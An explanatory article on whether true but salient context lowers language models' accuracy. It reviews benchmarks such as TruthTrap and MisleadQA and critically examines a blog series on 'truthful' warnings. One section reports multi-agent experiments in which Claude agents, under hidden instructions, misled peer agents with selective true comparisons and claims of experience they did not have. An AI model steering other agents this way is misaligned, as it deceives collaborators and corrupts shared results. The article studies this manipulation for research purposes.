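# Can true but salient context suppress a language model's correct answers, and by what mechanism?

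## What does it mean for a true statement to suppress a correct answer?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions using both the information stored in their weights during training and the text supplied with the question in the prompt. Search tools, uploaded documents and earlier parts of a conversation all add text to the prompt. This added text usually helps, but it can also lead a model to a wrong answer, even when it is true.

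*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on quiz questions about Iran. One question asked whether the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from Switzerland, Germany, Austria or France. The correct answer is Switzerland, because Jamalzadeh married Josephine, a Swiss student, in 1914. In one version of the test, the prompt also contained a sentence about his second marriage, in 1931, to Margaret Egert, a German student in Geneva. That sentence is accurate but irrelevant to the question. Most of the models given this version answered Germany; the exceptions were the Mistral and LLaMA models.

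The case leaves much unresolved. Some of those models might have picked Germany anyway, and any extra sentence might have had the same effect. A person given a fact along with a question could also reasonably assume it was included because it answers the question.

An off-target fact is a true statement that does not affect which answer to the question is correct. Suppression occurs when added context lowers the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not its top answer changes. Salience is how strongly a statement's wording, format or position marks it as important. It is a property of the text, so a line in capitals that begins with "WARNING" is salient regardless of how a model responds to it.

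### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. "Abuja", for instance, may begin with the token "Abu". At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

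Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers usually describe their internals using the framework from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token in the prompt starts out as a list of numbers. Each layer takes in the current list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into logits.

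Because layers only add, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component of the model (a rescaling step complicates this slightly). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress how useful this is for tracing a prediction to its sources in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A researcher can measure how much one component raised or lowered the score of "Switzerland". Ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the computation, then shows whether the answer depends on that component.

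The components are feedforward blocks and attention heads. Feedforward blocks work on each position separately. One common interpretation treats them as a memory, where patterns in the running state trigger stored content that the block adds to that state. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head forms a query and compares it with the key at every position available to it, giving closer matches higher scores. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of the values (the content at each position).

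Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the attention weight on the evidence for an answer as

a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s\* is the attention score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Thousands of tokens with low scores barely enlarge the denominator. A few close matches can cut a\* in half. So a transformer contains competition of the same mathematical form in two places: pieces of text compete for a head's attention weight, and possible next tokens compete for output probability.

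The causal mask lets an attention head draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so the order of the prompt matters. TruthTrap's prompts put the extra sentence after the question and the options, so the sentence cannot change the model's internal representation of either. It can affect only its own position and later ones, including the position where the model produces its answer. If the extra sentence came first, it could affect how the model represents every word of the question.

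A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without help from the prompt. The hint version of the Jamalzadeh question doesn't include where the first wife came from, so a model has to recall it. In other tests, the answer is in the prompt. Liu's experiments hide a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and then ask for the code, which no model could have learned in training. An added statement can interfere with recall in the first kind of test and with finding the answer in the prompt in the second, and the two failures may not have the same cause.

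### Four conditions

To establish that a true statement suppressed a correct answer, an experimenter has to show that:

1. the added statement is true;
2. it does not change the right answer;
3. the model favours the right answer without it;
4. the probability of that answer falls further than it does after neutral text of equal length.

A true statement can mislead if it does not apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) treats a statement as a scope (which person, time or place) paired with a value. The statement is true if the value is right for that scope, and it applies to the question only if the question has the same scope. For example, if the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a statement giving the correct figure for 1 January 2016 is true but does not apply. People sometimes use true statements to mislead on purpose, which is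 called paltering.

It is harder to judge whether the right answer stays the same, because an added sentence can change what a question seems to mean. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its leading continuations included "love" and "football". When a true sentence about Russia's main language came first, "Spanish" became the top continuation. The added sentence makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language, without giving that name. An addition could also lead a reader to a different but defensible reading of a vague question, and a new answer would then not be a mistake. Clean tests therefore need questions that state their full scope.

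A model must also answer a question correctly without the context before the context can suppress its answer. With no added text, the models in TruthTrap chose correctly only about 48% of the time, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A fall in overall accuracy on such questions combines cases where the model lost an answer it knew with cases where the context redirected a guess. Wang and colleagues therefore count, for each model, only the questions it answers correctly without context, which left between 388 and 512 of their 959 questions. On those, a true statement with the wrong scope moved 29.3% of answers to the wrong option it supported.

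Lucky guesses can pass even this filter. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues rearranged the answer options and kept only the questions that a model got right in all three arrangements. About 62% of the previously accepted questions remained. The share of correct answers that the true statement suppressed fell from 27.7% to 18.4%, so answers that a model gives consistently are harder to suppress, though many are still lost.

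The comparison with neutral text controls for length, since any addition makes the prompt longer and length alone may lower accuracy. In one example from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a short problem set x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model correctly gave x3 as 146. When the experimenters inserted 25,000 spaces before the question, the model repeated all the conditions correctly but answered that x3 could not be determined.

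Liu disputes how far this generalises. In the secret-code task, neutral text left accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00 on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, even at 32,000 tokens. Whitespace was a poor substitute for neutral text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, about 4,000 tokens of ordinary neutral filler lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. A control that itself lowers accuracy would hide part of the effect of the statement being tested. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark for questions about documents, matches the length of its distractors more carefully. For gpt-5-mini, documents on the same topic lowered accuracy slightly more than random documents of equal length, which left it near the baseline.

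Short additions also need a control. Niu and colleagues put unrelated true sentences, such as one naming the capital of Canada, before questions. The average probability of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.38 to 0.35. A single random word lowered it from 0.38 to 0.34. The comparison is rough, since a word and a sentence differ in length and the word may itself distract. On these figures, though, the unrelated facts did no more harm than a random word, so they fail the fourth condition. True facts of the same kind as the one in question, such as another country's capital before a question about a capital, raised the average probability from 0.39 to 0.47.

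Liu's measure of the loss from added text is log(p_short / p_added), where p_short and p_added are the probabilities of the correct answer without and with the addition. Subtracting the loss for neutral text from the loss for the statement cancels p_short and leaves log(p_neutral / p_added), where p_neutral is the probability of the correct answer with the neutral text. If this is positive, the statement's content has lowered the probability of the correct answer beyond any effect of the neutral text.

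### The same fall from two causes

Suppose that a question has three possible answers, and that with nothing added the model gives the correct one a logit of 4 and its rivals 2 and 1. The probability of the correct answer is

e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.84

The table below gives the result of three possible changes.

| Change after the added statement | Logits | Correct answer | First rival | Second rival |
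|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| First rival gains 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| First rival gains 3 | 4, 5, 1 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Correct answer loses 2.7 | 1.3, 2, 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

When the first rival gains only 1, the correct answer loses 13 points of probability but remains on top. A multiple-choice test that records only the model's first choice would miss this drop. An unrelated true fact had a similarly modest effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the average probability of the right answer to questions about capital cities from 0.82 to 0.74. Such a drop matters less to a user who always gets the top answer. It matters more when the system picks its output at random according to the probabilities, as many do. It can also show an effect building up before any answer flips.

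The correct answer ends at the same probability, 0.27, in the last two rows of the table. In one row its logit is unchanged and a rival has overtaken it, while in the other its logit has fallen and the rivals' logits are unchanged. A repair that works for one case might do nothing for the other. The rivals' probabilities can help distinguish the cases, because boosting a single rival changes the ratio between the two rivals, while lowering the correct answer's logit does not. But softmax depends only on differences between logits, so raising both rivals' logits by 2.7 would produce exactly the probabilities in the bottom row. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to look at which components changed their contributions, and intervene on them.

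Real models can show both changes together. Over all the kinds of question that Niu and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated true sentence lowered the average logit of the correct answer from 16.68 to 15.45 and raised that of the distracting word in the sentence from 3.05 to 7.96. The distracting word's probability still reached only about 0.0025, because it had started near zero. Its gain accounts for less than a tenth of the probability that the correct answer lost; the rest went to other tokens. A large rise in a rival's logit is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the rival displaced the correct answer.

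Researchers have proposed or tested four explanations that could apply to cases like Jamalzadeh's. The added statement may take attention weight away from the evidence, which can be a passage in the prompt or a decisive word in the question, such as "first". It may make rival answers more likely, for example through contextual entrainment, the tendency Niu and colleagues found in models to give higher scores to tokens that already appeared in the prompt. The model may reasonably infer that the statement matters to the answer, on the assumption that people supply facts because they are relevant. Or the model may still represent the correct answer internally but fail to use it.

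These can overlap. Lost attention would most naturally produce the outcome in the bottom row of the table, and entrainment the outcome in the row above it, but a reasonable inference could produce either. A model might keep its knowledge intact in all of these cases.

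## What did the 2026 experiments with truthful warnings find?

In April 2026 an independent researcher who writes as bigsnarfdude, a security and machine-learning engineer, published a series of blog posts claiming that a true statement can draw so much of a model's attention that the model stops using a valid answer in its own prompt. The idea came from groups of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and can run programs. bigsnarfdude (2026) noticed that when one agent posted a confident remark about a shared problem, the model reading it would defer to it, even though every word was true. The researcher then looked for the cause in single models, first Gemma 3 and later the much smaller GPT-2.

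### One warning in GPT-2

*Adversarial Truth* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current models. The prompt described a boundary value problem, a differential equation whose solution must meet set conditions at both ends of an interval. Such a problem can have several solutions, or branches. The prompt listed a positive branch with an offset of +1.42 and a negative branch with an offset of −1.42. Both had a residual, the error left after substituting the numerical solution into the equation, of 3.25 × 10⁻¹², so they were equally good by this measure. The prompt then added a message and asked which branch to investigate.

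The neutral message said that both branches had equal residuals. The warning, with several words in capitals, said that negative values were critical and unstable in "legacy solvers", meaning older software. Another version followed the warning with a correction that described the negative branch's residuals as perfect. bigsnarfdude measured both the probability that the next token would be "negative" and the attention from the last position to the negative branch's tokens.

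| Added text | Probability of "negative" | Attention to the negative branch |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 0.1611 | 0.0161 |
| Warning | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
| Warning and correction | not reported | 0.0142 |

The warning cut the probability by a factor of about 37, which corresponds to a drop of 3.8 in the logit of "negative" if no other logit changed. This is a very large effect, since unrelated true sentences lowered Llama-3.1-8B's probability by only a few points on average, but it comes from a single prompt.

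It is much less clear that the model lost a correct answer. bigsnarfdude calls "negative" the "ground-truth answer", but the prompt presents two equally valid branches and asks which one to look into, so either reply is acceptable. The probability of "negative" therefore measures a preference, and the warning gives some reason to change it. A person told that negative values cause trouble might sensibly take that as advice to start with the positive branch. If the prompt had given the negative branch a smaller residual and asked which branch had the smaller one, "negative" would have been correct regardless of any remark about old software.

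The figures also do not establish what the model favoured beforehand. There was no run without an added message, and bigsnarfdude does not report the probability of "positive" or of the model's top choice. The missing 16 points may have gone to "positive", which would mean the warning moved the model from one branch to the other, or to words that name neither branch. GPT-2 is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so an alarmed message in capitals could change what sort of text it predicts next.

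The experiments also assume that the warning is true. bigsnarfdude defends this assumption by noting that negative values *can* be unstable in legacy solvers, but the warning omits "can", names no solver and cites no evidence.

The warning and the neutral message are roughly similar in length, at seven words against ten, though the capitals probably break into extra tokens. Their other differences are larger. The warning names one branch, criticises it and uses urgent words, while the neutral message does none of these things and also endorses both branches. Separating the possible causes would require at least four more messages.

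| Message to add | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| The same warning in calm, lower-case wording | Urgent style from content |
| The same urgent warning about positive values | A response to the named branch from a general disturbance |
| An urgent warning about something unrelated, such as disk space | Urgency from criticism of a branch |
| A calm sentence that mentions negative values without criticising them | Naming the branch from criticising it |

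Naming could even work in the opposite direction. Contextual entrainment would lead one to expect that another mention of "negative" raises its probability.

### The attention figures

bigsnarfdude concludes that the warning took attention away from the negative branch, and the numbers look like excellent support. Probability and attention both fell by exactly 97.27%. The match is too good. Dividing the two probabilities by ten and rounding to four decimal places gives 0.0161 and 0.0004, which are the two attention figures.

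No constant factor links attention weights to a token's probability in a transformer. The probability also depends on the content that the attention heads carry forward, the feedforward blocks and the logits of all the other tokens. Attention weights could fall by half without changing the probability, and the probability could fall by half without any change in the attention weights. A reused variable or a leftover placeholder in the script would produce such a match. Chance could also produce it, but that is very unlikely.

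The attention figures are also oddly small. The published code snippet averages attention over heads and over the branch's tokens, then sums the results across all twelve layers. If that code produced the table, the average head gave each of those tokens a weight of about 0.00003 after the warning. The prompt is probably under 100 tokens long, so an even spread would give each token more than 0.01. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 heads, and some of them spread their attention broadly or attend by position more than meaning. To produce such a low average, one extra sentence would have to cut nearly every head's attention to the branch to almost zero. The snippet covers only the attention measurement, so it can't show why the attention figures match the probabilities. Rerunning the experiment would settle this, and bigsnarfdude notes that it needs only a laptop. Until someone does, the attention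 column, including the return to 0.0142 after the correction, is not usable evidence.

Even a genuine return would fit badly with the idea that loud wording takes attention away from other text. The warning was still in the prompt when the correction arrived, and later text cannot change the keys of earlier tokens. Only the query at the last position could have changed. How much attention the warning drew would then have depended on the rest of the prompt, not just on capitals and exclamation marks. The companion derivation, in which an urgent message takes nearly all the attention, does not support that idea, because bigsnarfdude (2026) chose its attention scores for illustration rather than measuring them.

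bigsnarfdude also compared the model's internal states at the tokens describing the two branches, with and without the warning. Their cosine similarity was 1.0000, meaning that they pointed in exactly the same direction. From this the post draws the conclusion that the knowledge was intact and only its retrieval had failed. But the descriptions came before the warning, so the causal mask guarantees this result, as bigsnarfdude acknowledges. A lie or a page of gibberish in place of the warning would have given the same 1.0000, so the comparison does not help to decide between a failure of retrieval and anything else.

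### Features inside Gemma 3

bigsnarfdude (2026) used a more capable model and a more elaborate method. The model was the instruction-tuned, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. The prompt described three solution branches (trivial, positive and negative) with identical residuals. Messages from supposed colleagues then arrived over five turns. The messages were balanced in one conversation, while in the other they described the negative branch as numerically unreliable.

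To see what changed inside the model, bigsnarfdude used sparse autoencoders, which Google had trained and published for Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to break a model's internal state into simpler parts. If x is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and position, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where c is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is a strength that is zero or positive. The dictionary of directions is much larger than the list x, but training penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given state. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero. The hope is that single features correspond to recognisable things, such as a language, a topic or a tone. Researchers usually label a feature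 by reading many passages on which it is strongly active and guessing what they share.

At layer 22, the model had 138 active features before any colleague wrote a message. The count fell to 116 after one steering message and later to about 107. In the balanced conversation, it rose to 162. bigsnarfdude describes the 22 features that disappeared after one message as starved of attention and says the knowledge is still in the weights.

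A count of features cannot show that. Gemma also has a causal mask, so the steering messages did not change the features at the branch descriptions. The difference must come from later positions, where the two conversations contain different words and so activate different features. A discussion that narrows to one topic may well activate fewer. bigsnarfdude concedes that changes of topic and requests for summaries also lower the count. The count also depends on the autoencoder, since a larger dictionary might split one feature into several.

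In the same post, bigsnarfdude also compares the features active while the model reads the results with those active while it replies, and treats the difference as knowledge that the model holds back. The reported difference falls from 42.93 with no steering to 25.43 when three quarters of the input is steering. bigsnarfdude presents this fall as a sign of damage, although by that definition stronger steering should increase the difference.

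The labels on individual features are no better supported. Features 149, 453 and 552 were active in at least five of six turns of the balanced conversation and disappeared after the first steering message, so bigsnarfdude takes them to encode an understanding of the negative branch. Features 50, 186 and 188 appeared mostly in the steered conversation. The post first treats these as traces of the colleague's framing and later calls them "manipulation-awareness features", but they might just as easily respond to talk of instability, to advice or to phrases like "in my experience". With many thousands of features in the dictionary, some will always be active in one short conversation and absent from another. A basic check on feature 186's label would be to read the passages that activate it in ordinary text, but the post includes none.

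bigsnarfdude then asked the steered model five increasingly direct questions and measured how far the three "negative branch" features returned.

| Question | Features recovered | Reply mentions the negative branch |
|---|---|---|
| What to prioritise | 44% | No |
| What about both branches | 10% | Yes |
| Tell me about the negative branch | 29% | Yes |
| Why not explore it equally | 1% | Yes |
| The colleague's claim lacks support in the data | 5% | Yes |

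The features may have had little to do with the negative branch in the first place. They recovered most on the only question where the model left the branch out, and least on a question where it discussed the branch. This explanation is simpler than the post's, which is that the model produced the right words from surface patterns while its understanding stayed inactive. The post did not test the same five questions after the balanced conversation, which would have shown how active the features normally are on such questions.

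### Three attempts to undo the effect

Observing features shows only what accompanies a change, so in *Good Science with Suppression*, bigsnarfdude (2026) intervened in three ways to find what caused a 56% drop in the activation of features counted as relevant to the task. Copying the model's layer 22 state from the balanced conversation into the steered one recovered 20.9% of the loss. Removing the supposed awareness features recovered 30.2%. Stopping the model from attending to the steering message recovered 10%.

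The attention result bears most directly on the claim that a salient message hijacks attention, but it fits that claim poorly. Blocking attention to the message reduced the effect by only 10%. If the block had covered every layer and every later position, the message could not have influenced the reply, and the effect should have vanished. So the block was probably partial, or the balanced conversation, which contained helpful messages of its own, differed from the steered one in ways that removing a message does not undo. The post does not state which layers the block covered, so the 10% could mean either that attention plays a small part or that the block left most of it untouched.

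The 20.9% has a similar problem. Replacing the whole layer 22 state would automatically restore every layer 22 feature, so the figure must come from replacing only part of the state or from measuring the effect somewhere else. bigsnarfdude infers from the 30.2% that awareness of manipulation uses up capacity that the task needs. But removing any features changes the state, and features in a crowded dictionary overlap, so some of the recovery may come from the disturbance alone. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much, but the post reports no such test. All three percentages measure the return of features, not whether the model became more likely to recommend the negative branch.

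In a follow-up, *Split Personality*, bigsnarfdude repeated the interventions on a larger Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, and got different results. The experiments covered both the base model and its instruction-tuned version.

| Intervention | 4B | 27B, instruction-tuned | 27B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the balanced state | 20.9% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Remove "awareness" features | 30.2% | 4.6% | 49.3% |
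| Block attention to the message | 10% | about 0% | 27% |

The loss of task features was even greater here, at 86.3% in the tuned model and 91.9% in the base model. Yet blocking attention to the message restored almost none of them in the tuned model. bigsnarfdude now argues that instruction tuning separates awareness from the task, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the two compete for capacity in a tuned model. The new account may be right for larger models. But either the block did not work or the message was not what made the features disappear, and both possibilities weaken an explanation based on attention.

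### Groups of agents

The multi-agent experiments are closer to ordinary use because the agents act on what they read. These experiments used researchRalph, a framework in which instances of Anthropic's model Claude propose experiments, run them and post the results to a shared file called the blackboard (bigsnarfdude, 2026). The agents had to solve a nonlinear differential equation with the same three kinds of branch. A solver checked each attempted solution.

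In *Civil War for the Truth* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), some agents had private instructions to draw the others away from the negative branch without fabricating results or contradicting anyone. In the clearest example, these agents compared the negative branch's residuals with those of the trivial branch, which were about 10⁸ times smaller. They did not mention that the residuals of the positive branch, the natural comparison, differed from the negative branch's by a factor of only 1.2. This is a pure case of paltering, or misleading with true statements, since every number they gave was correct.

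bigsnarfdude reports more than 1,500 experiments with two to eight agents, of which up to half were steering. An experiment here is one solver run by one agent. Agents in the same group read each other's posts, so their runs are not independent, and the effect on a group has to be judged by the number of groups. bigsnarfdude lists six campaigns.

| Agents | Steering agents | Share | Reported outcome |
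|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | Group resisted |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | Group resisted (two campaigns) |
| 8 | 3 | 37.5% | Exploration shifted by 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | Steering prevailed |
| 8, unable to tell the branches apart | 3 | 37.5% | No effect |

bigsnarfdude concludes from these results that groups correct themselves until about 37.5% of their members are steering. That threshold rests on one campaign, and a rule that two steering agents are enough to sway a group of any size would fit the data equally well. Every group that resisted while it could see the branches had a single steering agent, and both groups that gave way had more than one.

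bigsnarfdude's formula for the threshold, 1/(1 + √k), adds little. Here k is the average number of checks an honest agent makes on each claim, and bigsnarfdude sets it at 3 to get 36.6%. Any k from about 3 to 9 would put the threshold between the campaigns at 25% and 37.5%. The post presents the formula as an empirical fit, not a derivation, but there is very little data to fit.

The 9% shift is hard to judge because the only run without steering agents that bigsnarfdude lists had two agents, not eight. In a separate set of runs, honest agents spent between 30% and 40% of their experiments on the negative branch, so a shift this size might be ordinary variation. The shift also concerns effort, and spending somewhat less time on one branch is not the same as losing a correct answer. The honest agents still had a solver that confirmed any negative solutions they found.

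Some of the posts rely on measures of influence that are weaker than they look. bigsnarfdude (2026) reports that in one campaign with four agents, 91% of the information flow came from or passed through the steering agent. In the underlying counts, that agent accounts for 10 of the 13 links in which one agent read what another had written, or 77%. The 91% is the share of the agent's own links that ran outward. It got most of those outward links by creating three files first, because the rules required everyone else to read them. This group was also one of those that resisted, so being widely read did not mean the agent changed what the others did. In a run with three steering agents among eight, bigsnarfdude (2026) found that one of the three reached nobody.

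bigsnarfdude puts most weight on the campaign in which the agents could not identify the branches. The steering agents used the same framing, and an honest agent even picked up some of their language, but its choice of experiments did not change. The post takes this as proof that the steering works through verification: agents check a claim, find it true and adjust. But an agent that cannot tell which branch it has found has no way of avoiding the negative one, whatever it has come to believe. The null result would follow on almost any theory. The posts also differ on what the agents could see. In one account they got results without branch labels, while in bigsnarfdude's later retelling they saw no results at all.

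### The repeats, and whether the statements were true

Nobody outside the series appears to have repeated these experiments. bigsnarfdude (2026) ran a gentler version of the steering instructions three times and measured how often the steering agent itself explored the negative branch. It did so in 0%, 12% and 32% of experiments, against 30–40% for honest agents. The average suggests a real effect, but the 0% run had only 19 experiments, and the 32% run falls within the honest range. These runs also measure something different, because an agent whose private briefing recommends other branches is following its instructions when it works on them.

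In the third run, the agent followed the briefing's suggestion until experiment 47, when it made a routine check of the negative branch. The solver returned a residual of 3.25 × 10⁻¹². The agent then found positive starting values that led to negative solutions, announced a major discovery and began exploring the branch in earnest. In this run, a clear result outweighed the briefing, which was still in the prompt.

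The episode also undermines the series' premise that its warnings were truthful. The briefing predicted that residuals on the negative branch would stop improving early, but the solver's results contradicted this. bigsnarfdude therefore calls the framing a lie, while maintaining that the agent never made up a result. In the larger campaigns, the instructions also had agents describe the negative branch as unstable in their own experience before they had any. The posts count two different things as truthful: a misleading comparison of true numbers and a claim to experience that the speaker lacks.

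Peer-reviewed work with a different design supports the broader worry. Hu et al. (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, built attacks on language-model agents from real rumour events and report that models from all 14 families they tested were vulnerable.

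## Do true but off-target facts lower accuracy in larger tests?

The Jamalzadeh question is one of 1,000 in TruthTrap, which covers ten subjects, from food to religion, in Farsi and English. Shafiei and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 draft 15 questions from each of 150 Farsi Wikipedia pages about Iran. Each question came with four options, an explanation that supports the correct answer, and a true hint that usually points to a wrong one. Two native Farsi speakers checked the drafts against Wikipedia, kept 1,000, and corrected an English translation.

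The annotators also made some hints more misleading. For a question about which Iranian province has the larger share of saffron cultivation, Claude's hint was that South Khorasan must grow a lot of saffron because it is a large province with many people. The annotators replaced this with the fact that saffron originated in a county of South Khorasan. They dropped any question for which they couldn't find a suitable hint. TruthTrap therefore measures the effect of carefully chosen facts, which is probably larger than the effect of facts that appear by accident.

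### Accuracy in TruthTrap

Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 answered each question with nothing added, with the explanation, and with the hint. The words "Here is a piece of information" introduced each explanation or hint. The prompt called for only an option number, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

The hint lowered average accuracy from 48.3% to 22.8% in English and from 48.4% to 24.7% in Farsi, slightly below random guessing. The models lost about half of their correct answers; the 25% drop that Shafiei and colleagues report is in percentage points. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from 22.7% to 67.1% in English and by a similar amount in Farsi. The explanation raised accuracy to 97% in both languages.

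The English results for each model, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Correct, nothing added | Correct with hint | Matching the hint, with hint | Correct with hint and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3 | 24.5 | 67.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 26.4 | 64.2 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 46.7 | 21.9 | 66.1 | 74.7 |
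| Gemma 3 27B | 45.9 | 19.1 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 68.6 | 77.2 |
| Command R7B | 36.5 | 15.6 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 15.5 | 70.3 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o resisted the hints best, and DeepSeek-V3 followed them most often. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that proprietary models lose less accuracy than open ones, but the English results barely support this. The three proprietary models (Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini) lost an average of 25 points, and the six open models lost 26. Claude lost 34 points, more than any open model except DeepSeek, even though it had drafted the questions.

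GPT-4o's Farsi scores appear to contain an error. In all ten subjects, its reported Farsi results with nothing added are identical to its English results with the hint. The Farsi figures are more likely to be the copy, because they show GPT-4o choosing the hinted option 42% of the time without a hint, about twice as often as the other models. The error affects only one of the nine models, so it changes the Farsi average very little.

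TruthTrap has no condition with neutral text of the same length as the hint. But length alone could hardly explain the results, because answers shifted toward the option the hint supported. In English, the two wrong options that the hint did not support drew about 29% of answers without the hint and 10% with it.

It is harder to tell how many of the lost answers the models really knew. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. For the English average,

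k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.483

which makes k about 0.31 and leaves 0.17 for lucky guesses. If the hint had spoiled every lucky guess and nothing else, accuracy would have fallen to 31%. It fell to 23%, so the hint must also have suppressed at least 8 points' worth of known answers, or about a quarter of them. Real models have partial knowledge and do not guess evenly, so this is only a rough estimate. It is still of the same order as the 18% to 29% that Wang and colleagues found in MisleadQA.

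### Did the models believe the hints?

Shafiei and colleagues also showed each model the hints on their own and asked whether they were true, false or uncertain. On average, the models labeled 45% of the English hints true, 12% false and 42% uncertain. Mistral Small labeled 11% true, yet it gave the answer that matched the hint 69% of the time when the hint was in the prompt.

The hints changed more answers when the model had not rated them true. In English, a hint changed 38% of answers when the model had rated it true, 44% when it had rated it false and 50% when it had rated it uncertain. A model that can't tell whether a fact about Iran is true has probably learned little about the subject, so its original answer would be easy to displace. A rating of "uncertain" also doesn't mean disbelief. A person who had never heard of Margaret Egert would give the same reply and might still use the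 sentence about her.

Since the models often could not verify a statement, its truth may matter less than how well its wording fits the question. MisleadQA allows a partial test, because each true statement has a false counterpart that gives the same value for the scope the question asks about. Wang and colleagues found that the false statements moved 75.4% of previously correct answers to the wrong option. The true statements, whose scope visibly differs from the question's, moved 29.3%, so the mismatch protected most answers but not all.

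The rates behind these averages varied widely. Five of the six models followed the true statement on 16% to 26% of questions, while OLMo-2-13B did so on 73%. The kind of mismatch also seemed to matter. The models followed the true statement 8% of the time in a set of questions where it was about the wrong place, and 74% of the time in a set where it was about a different person or thing with the same name. The two sets came from different sources, so their content and wording may explain some of the gap.

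### When the prompt also contains the answer

In an appendix to TruthTrap, Shafiei and colleagues gave the models the explanation and the hint together. Average accuracy was about 82% in English and 83% in Farsi, around 14 points lower than with the explanation alone. Accuracy did not drop for Claude and GPT-4o, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93% to 57% in English. So for the weaker models, a true hint could suppress an answer that was in the prompt.

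MisleadQA gives a very different result for the same kind of test. When Wang and colleagues added a statement of the correct answer, the share of answers that followed the true but misleading statement fell from 29.2% to 0.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share was 0.1%. In contrast, 21% of answers still followed false statements.

The wording of the statements may explain much of the difference. Every statement in MisleadQA gives its full scope, so one of the two matches the question almost word for word. TruthTrap's hints often omit the detail that would rule them out, as when the hint about Jamalzadeh does not mention that the marriage was his second. TruthTrap also kept questions that a model could not answer unaided, whereas Wang and colleagues had filtered them out.

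### Stray remarks in medical questions

TruthTrap's hints are about the right subject, but *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tests remarks that no doctor would consider. For each multiple-choice question in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o wrote a sentence using a term from a wrong answer. Some sentences use the term outside a medical context. In a question about a boy with a urinary infection, the patient jokes that a novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated this as a clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA.

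Other sentences give a medical detail about someone other than the patient. One case describes a drowsy man who smells of alcohol and adds that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o then diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

The sentences lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 17.9 points across 29 models. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, and general-purpose open models lost nearly 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were among the most robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

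These remarks describe fictional patients, so no one could check them, and they are true only within the case. Vishwanath and colleagues came closer to testing true statements by adding a paragraph from the standard textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. A search system had picked the paragraph for its similarity to the question. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. But a paragraph is much longer than a one-line remark, and the test had no neutral text for comparison.

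*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder version of the test with one-sentence remarks. A language model wrote up to eight remarks for each wrong option, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that pushed that same model furthest from the correct answer. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points, compared with 7 to 13 on the original remarks. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the new questions and judged that none of the remarks changed the correct answer.

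Hong and colleagues also wrote remarks that pointed to the correct option. Four models averaged about 65% accuracy with no remark, 41% with a remark that pointed to a wrong option and 79% with one that pointed to the correct option. If the extra length were the main problem, both kinds of remark would have lowered accuracy.

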